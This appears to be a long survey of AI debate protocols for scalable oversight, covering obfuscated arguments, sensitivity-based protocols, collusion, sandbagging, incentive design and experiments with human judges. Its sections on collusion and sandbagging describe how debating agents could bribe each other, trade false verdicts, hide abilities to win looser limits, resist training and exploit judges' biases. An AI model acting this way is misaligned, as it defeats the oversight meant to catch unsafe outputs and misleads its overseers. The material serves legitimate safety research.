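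Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If Alice could tell which of her ten tests was unsound, she could pick it and say that Bob's 90% was too high. The judge would agree, and Alice would earn 0.90 for a lie instead of 0.25 for the truth. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that Bob should be the same model as Alice or a similar one, and should be able to see her reasoning or context. If Alice is a much stronger model, he expects the guarantee to fail.

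### Barnes's objection

Barnes praised the technical work, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, "a bit misleading". She argued that judges could always protect themselves by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the hard part is doing so without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her original post.

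Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, asked whether most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had understood this. Anyone who had thought such arguments could make a judge accept false answers should find the new result reassuring. Barnes answered that she had always seen it as a completeness problem.

Irving agreed with her. He wanted more debates between people, and datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving had also said in their post that they did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. The July 2026 version of the paper has the same title, but its abstract claims only to mitigate the problem.

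The protocol removes Alice's reward for obfuscating, but it doesn't help a judge to recognise a true argument that is long and fragile.

Barnes saw two possible solutions. Obfuscated arguments might turn out to be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because agents can usually support what they know with short, stable arguments. Or someone might design a protocol for determining whether the agents would notice a flaw in an argument if there were one. In the proof that a primality test works, for example, the agents understand the mathematics well enough to see quickly whether a proposed lemma is true. If they can't find a mistake in such an argument, the judge has good reason to trust it, even if it is long and fragile.

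### Measuring sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stability condition but simplifies the protocol so that Bob no longer estimates anything. Instead, he measures how easily a few errors could overturn Alice's argument, and if the argument is robust enough, he picks one of her sub-claims at random.

They measure this with *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. In their example, the judge will accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice lists 99 papers and says which ones meet both conditions. A *sensitive block* is a set of papers for which reversing Alice's answers would change the conclusion. If she says that 66 papers meet the conditions, any 17 of those form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves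 only 49, and a majority is 50.

To calculate *ρ*, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_B of zero or more. The blocks that contain any one paper may have a total weight of at most 1. Then *ρ* is the largest total weight that all the blocks together can have:

*ρ* = max Σ_B *w*_B, where Σ_(B containing i) *w*_B ≤ 1 for every paper *i*.

This is a *linear program*, a problem of maximizing a sum under limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a partner, called its *dual*, with the same answer. Here the dual gives a weight *t*ᵢ of zero or more to each paper instead of each block. Every sensitive block must contain papers with a total weight of at least 1, and *ρ* is the smallest total weight that achieves this:

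*ρ* = min Σᵢ *t*ᵢ, where Σ_(i in B) *t*ᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive block *B*.

Giving each of Alice's 66 papers a weight of 1/17 is enough, because the weights of any 17 papers then add up to 1. The total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9. Dividing the same total equally among all blocks of 17 papers also satisfies the first program, so neither figure can be improved and *ρ* is about 3.9. Li and colleagues round this to 4, which is the exact value for two thirds of a very large number of papers.

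If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error overturns her majority. Each of the 50 is then a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so *ρ* is 50. If the conclusion required all 99 papers to be right, *ρ* would be 99.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an argument is *ρ*-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most *ρ*, so the two protocols suit the same arguments.

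### Catching a lie at random

The agents agree beforehand on a limit for *ρ*, and on the rule that turns answers to sub-claims into a conclusion. After Alice has answered the main question, each level has three steps:

1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and answers each one. If her answers don't imply her answer to the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If *ρ* is over the limit, she loses.
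3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weights *t*ᵢ, and the debate continues with that sub-claim.

After *d* levels, the judge answers the one sub-claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

An honest Alice who can answer every sub-claim, and who has an argument within the limit, always wins. If her main answer is false, Bob catches her with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*). Her answers to the sub-claims then imply something false, so at least one is wrong, and correcting all the wrong ones would change the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore form a sensitive block. The papers in this block have a total weight of at least 1, and all the papers together have a weight of at most *ρ*, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*. Alice must then defend another false claim, and the same reasoning applies at the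 next level. After *d* levels, the judge sees a false claim with probability at least *ρ*^(−*d*).

Alice gains nothing by hiding her wrong answers, because Bob never needs to know which ones they are. In the example with 66 papers, at least 17 of her answers must be wrong if she is lying, so if Bob picks one of the 66 at random, it will be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

The next table is for an argument with three levels and 99 sub-claims in each split, which gives 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom. All levels are assumed to be equally sensitive, and the values of *ρ* in the first two rows are rounded slightly upward.

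| What Alice claims at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | *ρ* | Chance that one run catches a lie | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 support it, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2 | at least 1/8 | 35 |
| 66 support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 4 | at least 1/64 | 293 |
| 50 support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | at least 1/125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 have to be right | 1 | 99 | at least 1/970,299 | about 4.5 million |

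With *ρ* = 4, the judge answers 293 questions instead of 970,299. If all 99 sub-claims have to be right, random checks take longer than reading the whole argument once.

Depth matters as much as *ρ*. Alice's argument from formal logic splits each claim into two, so *ρ* is only 2 at each level. But the argument has ten levels, so the chance of catching her is 1 in 1,024.

The savings also depend on every level being robust. Support from a majority of papers may be a robust reason to accept an assumption, but a paper is usually sound only if its data, method and calculations are all sound. If the second and third levels each require three things to be true, *ρ* is 3 at those levels, and the chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 36 (4 × 3 × 3). This minimum is much smaller if a paper depends on a thousand lines of code that must all be correct.

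The proof's figure of 293 runs assumes a judge who always agrees with an honest Alice. If the judge disagreed with her about 1% of the claims at the bottom, she would lose at least one run about 95% of the time. The judge could allow for some losses, but would then need well over a thousand runs to separate honest agents from dishonest ones this reliably. People's judgements are often less consistent than a 1% disagreement rate implies.

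### How the two guarantees compare

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|
| What Bob does | Estimates probabilities | Measures sensitivity and picks at random |
| Who chooses the next sub-claim | Alice | Bob |
| When lying fails | On average, over many questions | On every question, after enough runs |
| Whether Bob's strategy depends on Alice's | Yes (Stackelberg condition) | No |
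| Whether Alice may know more than Bob | No | Yes |

In prover-estimator debate, Alice could be wrong about the one question that matters and still have a good average. In the new protocol, each run has a probability of at least *ρ*^(−*d*) of catching her, regardless of the question or how clever she is.

Li and colleagues also say that honesty is a dominant strategy for both agents. This is true for Alice when she has an argument within the limit, since she then wins every run by being honest. It is only approximately true for Bob. If he happened to know which sub-claim was false, he could catch Alice more often by going straight to it than by picking at random. But after enough runs, picking at random catches her almost every time, so he would gain little by switching. The important improvement is that one fixed strategy for Bob works against every possible Alice.

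The new protocol can also be easier for Bob to follow. For a majority vote, he can work out the weights from the counts alone, even with 99 papers. Working out the weights for a complicated rule could take far longer, because the linear program has one condition for every sensitive block, and 99 sub-claims can form up to 2⁹⁹ blocks.

Li and colleagues' protocol is simple, but it makes no use of what Bob knows. In the disputes about trees and primes, Bob pointed directly to the error. Here he picks at random even if he can see the error, so a simple program could replace him. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use his knowledge to handle arguments that are more sensitive to error.

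### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove a limit on every protocol of this kind. They suppose that the judge and an honest Bob work together, see the whole argument at once and talk to Alice as much as they like. They may then ask *m* questions about the claims at the bottom. If every level has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*, they need

*m* ≥ (1 − 2*ε*)*ρ*^*d*

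questions to reach the right conclusion with probability at least 1 − *ε*. With *ρ* = 4, three levels and an error rate of 1%, this is at least 63 questions. Their own protocol needs 293 in the example, so another protocol could save some effort but could not make the problem much easier.

The case of 50 papers out of 99 shows why. Suppose all 50 support the assumption, and the judge and Bob read 25 of them at random. In a second world, one of the 50 is flawed and everything else is the same. Half the time, they don't read the flawed paper, so they see the same thing in both worlds. Choosing the 25 more cleverly doesn't help, because they still read at least one of the 50 no more than half the time, and the flaw could be in that one. The general proof uses the linear program to find a sensitive block that they are unlikely to touch.

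The limit holds for each particular argument, so Li and colleagues call their protocol *instance-optimal*. If Alice's best argument for an answer is very sensitive, no change to the rules will make that argument easy to check.

The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom are different, since a single answer would otherwise settle several of them. It also assumes that the agents can learn about human judgement only by asking. An answer to one question therefore gives them no information about any other.

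Real judgements are more connected than this. If a judge explains why she rejected one paper's sampling method, the agents can guess what she will think of another paper that used the same method. Nobody can inspect human judgement the way they can read code. *How to Avoid Debate* goes beyond this setting by assuming that the judge's answers follow an algebraic pattern, but that would be hard to establish for a person. Li and colleagues think a weaker assumption might still help.

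The limit also counts every question, whether Bob or the judge answers it. If Bob can predict the judge's answers with little computation, he can check all 970,299 claims himself and bring her only the one he thinks is false. Doubly-efficient debate works this way, and the judge may need to answer only one question. The new protocol is most useful when the full argument is too long even for the agents to check.

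### Which arguments fail

Long proofs fail the condition, as does any other argument in which one error is enough to overturn the conclusion. Barnes pointed this out in 2025, when the condition didn't let errors grow at all from one level to the next. The current version permits some growth, so an argument with three necessary steps can pass if the limit is 3. But when every part is necessary, *ρ* equals the number of parts and *ρ*^*d* equals the number of claims at the bottom, so the judge saves no work.

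Many claims about safety have this form. To show that a program never sends users' passwords to an attacker, Alice has to show that none of its 10,000 lines does so. One bad line would make the claim false, so *ρ* is 10,000 if she argues line by line. The employer in Christiano's story has the same problem, because one hidden feature could make the whole design harmful. Li and colleagues find it natural to distrust an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgements all being right. That distrust is sensible, but it doesn't give the employer another way to learn that the design is safe.

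For mathematical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that agents could write machine-checkable proofs in Lean, and use debate only for claims that rest on messy evidence. This would work well if most important claims were clearly of one kind or the other, which they describe as an optimistic hope. The password claim might be formally provable, but a claim that a design will have good effects on its users probably would not be.

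Alice can sometimes make a fragile argument more stable by adding independent evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say that some version of the argument will be stable if its lowest-level claims have enough independent evidence. The method goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build reliable machines from unreliable parts by having the parts vote. The judge must then decide whether the evidence is independent. Three tests that share faulty code may fail together, and three papers may rely on the same dataset.

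It is still unclear how often agents could find stable arguments if they tried. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. She also mentioned Christiano's example of a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation. Such a model seems to have no stable argument available, because even if it translates a sentence correctly, it has little evidence that a person could check.

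Pfau proposed a test based on mathematics textbooks. The agents debate whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and they can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest agent can offer a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one has to explain why its version is more natural. Researchers rely on similar judgements when they decide what to try next, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for such a judgement would look like.

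## Agents that collude, hide ability or want something else

An agent may have a stable, true argument and still not want to make it. The proofs about debate assume that Alice and Bob care only about points, and that Bob loses exactly what Alice gains. Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy only within the debate game, where nothing counts except the protocol's payoff. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a model trained by debate is safe, also requires honesty at the equilibrium of that game. The game does not model an agent that cares what the judge does after the verdict.

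### A stake outside the game

Suppose Alice and Bob debate whether a program is safe to release. The winner gains *s* points and the loser loses *s*. The program isn't safe, but Alice says it is, and Bob can show that she is lying. Its release would be worth *v* points to each of them, perhaps because it would give them more computing power.

If he does, he gains *s*. If he lets her win, he loses *s* but gains *v* from the release. He therefore refutes the lie only if *s* > *v* − *s*, or

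2*s* > *v*.

With *s* = 10 and *v* = 15, Bob earns 10 by refuting the lie and 5 by letting it pass. If *v* is 30, he earns 20 by letting it pass. If the rules let him agree with Alice without losing anything, as in the dispute about the library, he objects only if *s* > *v*, so the stakes have to be twice as high to make him object.

An unreliable judge doesn't change the threshold. If she recognises the flaw with probability *q*, trying to refute the lie changes Bob's expected payoff by *q*(2*s* − *v*), which is still positive only when 2*s* > *v*. But finding the flaw takes work, and if *q* is small the gain may not justify it.

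The judge can raise the stake *s*, but she doesn't know *v*, and Bob may care little about points. If he values them a thousandth as much as she assumed, she must raise the stake a thousandfold, and if he doesn't value them at all, no stake is high enough. Rauba and colleagues cite tests in which models avoided misbehaviour only when they had no conflicting goal and faced no threat, so the judge can't safely assume that *v* is zero.

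Training helps because *v* is not part of the score that shapes Bob's behaviour. If he sometimes refutes lies, training will make him do so more often, but if he never does, it has nothing to reinforce.

Outside stakes do more damage when the judge scores agents on the probabilities they report. Suppose she releases any program that an agent rates at least 90% likely to work, and scores the rating with the quadratic rule. An agent that believes the chance is 70% loses 0.04 points on average by saying 90%, so it will exaggerate if the release is worth more than that to it. If she multiplies the scores by 100, an agent that believes the chance is 89% still loses only 0.01 points by saying 90%. However large the multiplier, some agents just below the threshold will exaggerate. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that a strictly proper scoring rule stops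 being strictly proper when the agent's chance of approval also depends on its report. One of the paper's remedies is to separate the roles, so that the agent rating the program gains nothing from its release and has no reason to exaggerate.

### Why zero-sum payoffs don't prevent all collusion

Agents that want only points can't both gain by colluding in a single zero-sum debate, because whatever one gains the other loses. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without zero-sum rewards, debaters have an incentive to work together, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but debate relies on each agent pointing out the other's flaws. If the judge rewards both whenever neither has exposed a lie, an agent can earn its reward by keeping quiet about the other's lies. The blog post *AI Unsafety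 via Non-Zero-Sum Debate* argues that several seemingly helpful changes might break debate in this way.

Christiano's group of mixed programs is not zero-sum, because the judge awards points for accepted proposals. Suppose Bob has proposed his password-stealing login page and only Carol has noticed. If she challenges him and he gives in, she gains 40 points and he loses 50. If she says nothing, he gains 30. Bob can therefore bribe Carol to stay silent, and any bribe between 40 and 80 points leaves both better off.

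In a zero-sum debate, collusion needs a gain from outside the debate, but even a small one may be enough if the agents meet repeatedly. Let *s* be 10 and *v* be 1, so that in a single debate Bob would certainly refute Alice. Suppose they take turns lying and letting each other win. Over 12 debates, their wins and losses cancel and each gains 12 from the false verdicts. If Bob refutes Alice in the first debate, he gains 10, and if she never cooperates again, he can expect nothing more. He does better to cooperate, provided that neither knows which debate will be the last. Otherwise Bob would refute her in the last one, she would expect this and refute him in the one before, and so on back to the first, so neither would cooperate at all.

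A side payment can achieve the same thing in a single debate. Suppose only Alice values the false verdict, at 1 point. She promises to return the 10 points she wins from Bob and add half a point. If Bob can rely on her promise, both gain half a point. Raising the stake *s* to 1,000 doesn't change this, because she still returns what she wins. A higher stake deters the deal only by giving Alice more reason to break her promise.

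Copies of one model may not need a deal to collude. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model plays both debaters, and if Alice's reward is *r*, Bob's is 1 − *r*. A model that cared about the total would receive 1 whoever won, so even a slight preference about the verdict could determine what it argued. The training rewards each role separately, but a model might still come to treat its two roles as one player. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) distinguishes settings where debaters pursue separate objectives from settings where they act as a single entity.

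Agents don't have to be copies of each other to collude. The blog post *Proof of Collusion* suggests that agents with different designs and goals might use a theorem of logic to prove that they will cooperate, if they can read each other's source code. This is speculative, but it points to a tradeoff in debate. Letting Bob see Alice's reasoning, or using the same model for both, helps him catch her lies but also helps them coordinate.

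### Remedies for collusion

*PROVE* (2026) trains agents to resist collusion, which it calls the central failure mode when AI systems check one another's work. Most other remedies try to make collusion less profitable or harder to arrange.

*Breaking the Secret* (2026) tested deposits and anonymous reporting in groups of language models. An agent forfeits its deposit if another agent exposes it as a colluder. Without this deposit, every model colluded all the time. Collusion also rose sharply without anonymity, because agents expected retaliation and kept silent. Reporters need to post a deposit too, or they could accuse honest agents without risking anything.

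*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) adapts methods people use against cartels, including leniency for members who confess, rewards for whistleblowers, and rotation of roles. It also notes that someone can copy or modify an AI agent with almost no effort, so the agent can escape a penalty. Collusion is also hard to distinguish from useful cooperation. Bob should agree with Alice when she tells the truth, but if she lies and he plays along, the judge sees the same agreement.

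Drexler is more optimistic. He argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and repeats in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that collusion gets harder as agents become more numerous and differ more in knowledge, situation and role, especially if some are competitors or auditors. Developers can arrange these conditions for systems that answer questions, but a debate between two copies of one model meets almost none of them.

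| Remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Raise the stakes | An upper limit on *v*, agents that want points, and no reliable side payments |
| Reward agents that expose a deal | Evidence the judge can check, and protection from retaliation |
| Take deposits | Agents that value the deposit and can't come back as new copies |
| Rotate opponents | Many agents that can't recognise their partners |
| Use different models and roles | Models that don't share a goal but are close enough in ability to catch one another |

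Larger groups of colluders are less stable, according to *Breaking the Secret*. If each member independently has a 5% chance of reporting the others, a pair keeps its secret 90% of the time and a group of ten only 60%. Copies of the same model may all decide the same way, so adding more of them may not make the group less stable.

### Hiding what an agent can do

An agent can also lose a debate on purpose and claim that it couldn't find the flaw. The judge then doesn't know what the agent wants or what it can do. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a preliminary paper by the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), treats both as the agent's private information.

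These protocols assume that an agent can hide ability but can't fake it. A strong chess program can lose to a beginner on purpose, but a weak one can't choose to beat a grandmaster. If a test is sound, its result therefore sets only a lower limit on an agent's ability. An agent that has obtained the answers can pass without the ability.

This one-sidedness gives the judge a reason to pay Bob for flaws he finds, since an agent that can't find any can't collect. If she instead fined him for every flaw he didn't report, she would punish him for flaws he couldn't see as well as for flaws he hid.

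Deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*. Bergemann and colleagues cite tests in which models did worse after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions. They also cite evidence that models can resist training by avoiding the behaviour that developers want to reinforce. If Bob never refutes a lie, for example, training has no refutations to reinforce.

### What any set of rules can achieve

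Bergemann and colleagues prove a *revelation principle* for such agents. If a protocol with one round of messages before the agents act produces some behaviour in equilibrium, a simpler protocol can produce the same behaviour. In the simpler protocol, each agent reports what it wants and what it can do, the judge recommends a plan of action, and no agent gains by lying, disobeying or both. This works because the judge can recommend whatever the agent would have done under the original protocol.

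The principle narrows the search for protocols, because if no protocol of the simpler kind produces some behaviour, no more complex one-round protocol will. But it guarantees only that honesty is one equilibrium. There may be others, so it doesn't make agents honest, and Bergemann and colleagues leave deterring collusion to future work.

A policy can be impossible to implement when preventing one lie encourages another. Suppose the judge wants to give a strong agent and a weak agent different permissions. The strong agent would gain 3 points by getting the weak one's permissions, and the weak agent would gain 1 point by getting the strong one's. To keep the strong agent honest, the judge has to give it at least 3 points more than the weak one. But the weak agent would then gain at least 4 points by claiming to be strong, and raising the weak agent's reward enough to prevent that would give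 the strong agent a reason to lie again.

If the weak agent can't pass the strong one's test, the loop breaks. The judge gives the strong agent 3 extra points, and both agents are honest. In general, when rewards depend only on the agent's report and action, the judge can get the agent to follow a policy if no loop of feasible lies has a positive total gain. A similar condition applies to what the agent learns after its report, so that it doesn't gain by acting as if it had learned something else.

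### Limits on a purchasing agent

In the paper's example of sandbagging, a judge can restrict an agent but not pay it. In dollar terms, the right amount to spend on a job is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000. The agent knows the right amount but wants to spend more. The judge sees only the result of a test of the largest purchase the agent can handle, and sets a spending limit. Her loss is the square of the difference between the amount spent and the right amount.

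If she knew the agent's ability and bias, the best limit would be the lower of the agent's ability and $1,000 minus the bias. A higher limit helps on expensive jobs but lets the agent overspend more. The table uses one of the paper's patterns, in which more capable agents are more biased, and assumes that abilities are spread evenly up to $1,000.

| Largest purchase the agent can handle | Extra it wants to spend | Best limit if the judge knew this | Best limit when the agent can sandbag |
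|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | $140 | $600 | $600 |
| $800 | $220 | $780 | about $750 |
| $1,000 | $300 | $700 | about $750 |

With the limits in the third column, the most able agent would pretend it could handle only $800, which would raise its limit from $700 to $780. The judge can't stop this by testing harder, so limits must never fall as measured ability rises. The best she can do is give all the more able agents the same limit, which with these numbers raises her expected loss from the most able agent by only about 1%.

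Sandbagging stops being a problem if more capable agents are less biased. Suppose the three agents, from least to most capable, want to overspend by $260, $180 and $100. The best spending limits are then $600, $800 and $900, so no agent gains by appearing weaker. The weaker agents would like the higher limits but can't pass the tests for them. The judge therefore does as well as if she knew each agent's ability.

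Both results require her to know how bias varies with ability, which may be what she most needs to find out about a new model.

### Using one agent to discipline another

With several agents, the judge can score each one's report against the others', as in peer prediction. Bergemann and colleagues use such scores to control what the agents do as well as what they say. The judge recommends an action to each agent and prohibits all others. Each agent's reward is the score for its report minus whatever it would privately gain from the recommended action. If every type of agent has different beliefs about the other agents, and the scores are large enough, the judge can get any behaviour the agents are capable of.

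The simplest example has two code reviewers, and half of the programs they review work. If a program works, neither reviewer sees a fault, and if it is broken, exactly one does. Both would like to approve everything. A reviewer who sees no fault puts the chance that the other saw none at 2/3, and expects to score 5/9 for reporting honestly and 1/3 for inventing a fault. A reviewer who sees a fault knows that the other saw none, and scores 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, and when both reviewers are honest, the judge approves only working programs.

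But the reviewers could score higher by colluding. Each scores 2/3 on average if both are honest, and 7/9 every time if they agree never to report a fault, which lets every broken program through. Either could score 1 by breaking the agreement, so they need some way to trust each other, which copies of one model might have.

The judge must also know what each type of agent believes about the others and be able to offer very large rewards. Bergemann and colleagues think such rewards are possible because points can be free to award. Points motivate an agent only if it wants them.

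Linking the agents' rewards requires different knowledge. Suppose Alice and Bob each estimate a cost, and the judge knows that they are biased by the same amount in opposite directions but doesn't know the amount. If Alice wants to overestimate by 0.2, Bob wants to underestimate by 0.2. The difference between their answers reveals the bias, so the judge corrects for it by basing both rewards on that difference. In one version, Alice's error falls from 0.2 to 0.02, and the judge can make it arbitrarily small.

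The method needs a known relationship between the two biases. If both agents want to overestimate by 0.2, their answers match, so they receive rewards as if they were unbiased, and both errors remain. The same happens with the two experts who both exaggerate the number of trees.

A weaker AI system can also choose a stronger one's rewards. In the paper's last example, the weak monitor knows the strong agent's bias but has its own bias too. The judge gives the monitor a menu of rewards designed to discourage lying. If the monitor misreports the strong agent's bias, the strong agent will sometimes take an extreme action that is very bad for the monitor. The monitor therefore reports honestly, and the strong agent does exactly what the judge wants. However, an honest mistake has the same effect as a lie, so if the monitor misjudges the bias by 0.05, the strong agent takes the extreme action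 about 5% of the time.

### Must some agents favour the truth?

These results support the view that incentives can be enough whatever the agents want. The judge doesn't need to change an agent's goals if she can cancel what it gains from acting on them. But she needs to know a lot about those goals, the agents must want her rewards enough, and they must not collude. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also points out that even if the verdict is correct, an agent can shape what else the transcript conveys by choosing which true claims to make and how to frame them.

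The opposing position is that the rules work only if some agents already favour the truth, as Christiano assumed for his bets. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) builds this assumption into its theory. Its debaters cooperate to fill gaps in the evidence because each one's payoff is how much it reduces uncertainty about the answer. This could work well with models that are trying to help. With self-interested agents, the judge would have to create that payoff, but she can't measure progress towards an answer she doesn't know.

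The second position is slightly too demanding. As with the trees, an agent that wants only points is enough, as long as the stake is worth the effort, the agent can find the flaw and it won't take a bribe. An agent that values the truth for its own sake is still safer, because it may refuse a bribe that an indifferent agent would accept, and it may object even when the points are worth little.

If all the agents want the same false verdict and can rely on one another, raising the stakes won't help, and the judge needs at least one agent outside the group. If each model has a 10% chance of being outside it, the judge has a 65% chance of finding at least one such agent among ten independently built models, but the chance may still be 10% with ten copies of the same model.

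## What tests of debate with judges have found

Agents that want to win still have to convince the judge. The proofs about debate assume that she will recognise the truth once the dispute is small enough. Since 2018, researchers have tested judges on questions with known answers.

### The usual design

In most experiments, the judge lacks some information or skill that the debaters have. She sees a question with two possible answers. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one, usually on the researchers' instructions. The judge then picks an answer, and the researchers compare her accuracy after a debate with her accuracy in other conditions.

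Researchers compare a judge's accuracy after a debate with her accuracy when she answers alone. They also compare it with her accuracy after *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign and that is right half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training from human feedback, where people rate a model's answer without hearing anyone object to it.

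A judge who always trusts the consultant will be right only half the time, so consultancy can be worse than no help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in the 2024 experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. When debate beats consultancy, the result may therefore show only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is often wrong. Some researchers instead use *open consultancy*, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

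### When the judge cannot see the evidence

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that had learned to identify a digit from a few pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

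These agents searched for moves that would win the debate, but they could only choose which pixels to show and couldn't lie about them. The demonstration tested whether an honest agent can find the evidence that matters, but not how debate works when agents can lie about the evidence.

Later experiments used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long passages. Two studies in 2022 found that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people hold longer debates before judges who saw only the arguments and short quotations from the passage. The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the consultancy errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence. Debates between copies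 of GPT-4 did not bring the same benefit.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one, and model judges were right 76% and 48% of the time. Judges also did better when the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments.

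The gains were large because a judge who hasn't read the passage can do little better than guess. Each debater can quote a sentence the other left out, so the debate gives the judge information as well as criticism. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too.

*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate still beat consultancy when the consultant was assigned an answer. But when nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

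The experiments with hidden passages support the premise that agents can show the judge decisive evidence and that she will use it. They don't test the more ambitious premise that a debate can break down reasoning she couldn't follow alone into steps she can follow.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues tested judges who had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants, and could cite reference sources. The judges gave an answer, asked questions over three rounds and then answered again. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

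| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about the same amount. Its ten-point lead over consultancy came mostly from people with mainstream views, who were talked out of correct answers in 23% of their consultancies but only 9% of their debates. Among sceptics, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

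Consultancy did so badly because judges often accepted the wrong answer when the consultant defended it. They did so in 63% of those sessions, and they chose the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant defended that. Judges could question the consultant, but they had nobody to tell them what the consultant had left out.

The judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies. Rahman and colleagues scored their stated confidence with the quadratic rule, where lower is better and always saying 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence was only slightly informative after a debate and was misleading after a consultancy.

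*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar topics. For example, a judge who believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed might have to decide whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market or funded early research. About half of the judges started with the wrong general belief. Each judge read one debate, with three short speeches from each side.

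Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%, after a consultancy. Carro and colleagues report that the rise was statistically significant, but the debate judges started below the 50% expected from guessing. Their scores correspond to 38 of 92 judges being right before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 had guessed at random the second time, at least 53 would have been right about 9% of the time.

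Two other groups also read debates before discussing their answers with others. Across all three groups combined, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, which would be unlikely if everyone were guessing. The benefit therefore looks real but modest. The consultancy group, with about 80 people, was too small to show reliably how much better debate is than consultancy.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges a related question instead of the one debated. These judges were right 58.4% of the time, and the researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The result could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from 49% to 67%.

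Judges' confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the COVID-19 study. When judges who had read a debate were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall. A developer could accept only these confident verdicts, but would have to discard about 72% of all verdicts.

### Rhetoric and speaking order

A debater that wants only to win might learn to exploit a judge's biases. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, a model rewrote one side's speeches to add length, jargon or logical fallacies, or to fix the judge's attention on an early piece of information. Each of the 369 judges read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents for naming the culprit.

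These changes moved verdicts toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average. They worked whether that side was right or wrong, so they weakened the connection between winning and being right. The study was too small to show which of the four techniques worked. Judges who could tell which side had used a technique were less likely to choose that side, but only 30% could tell.

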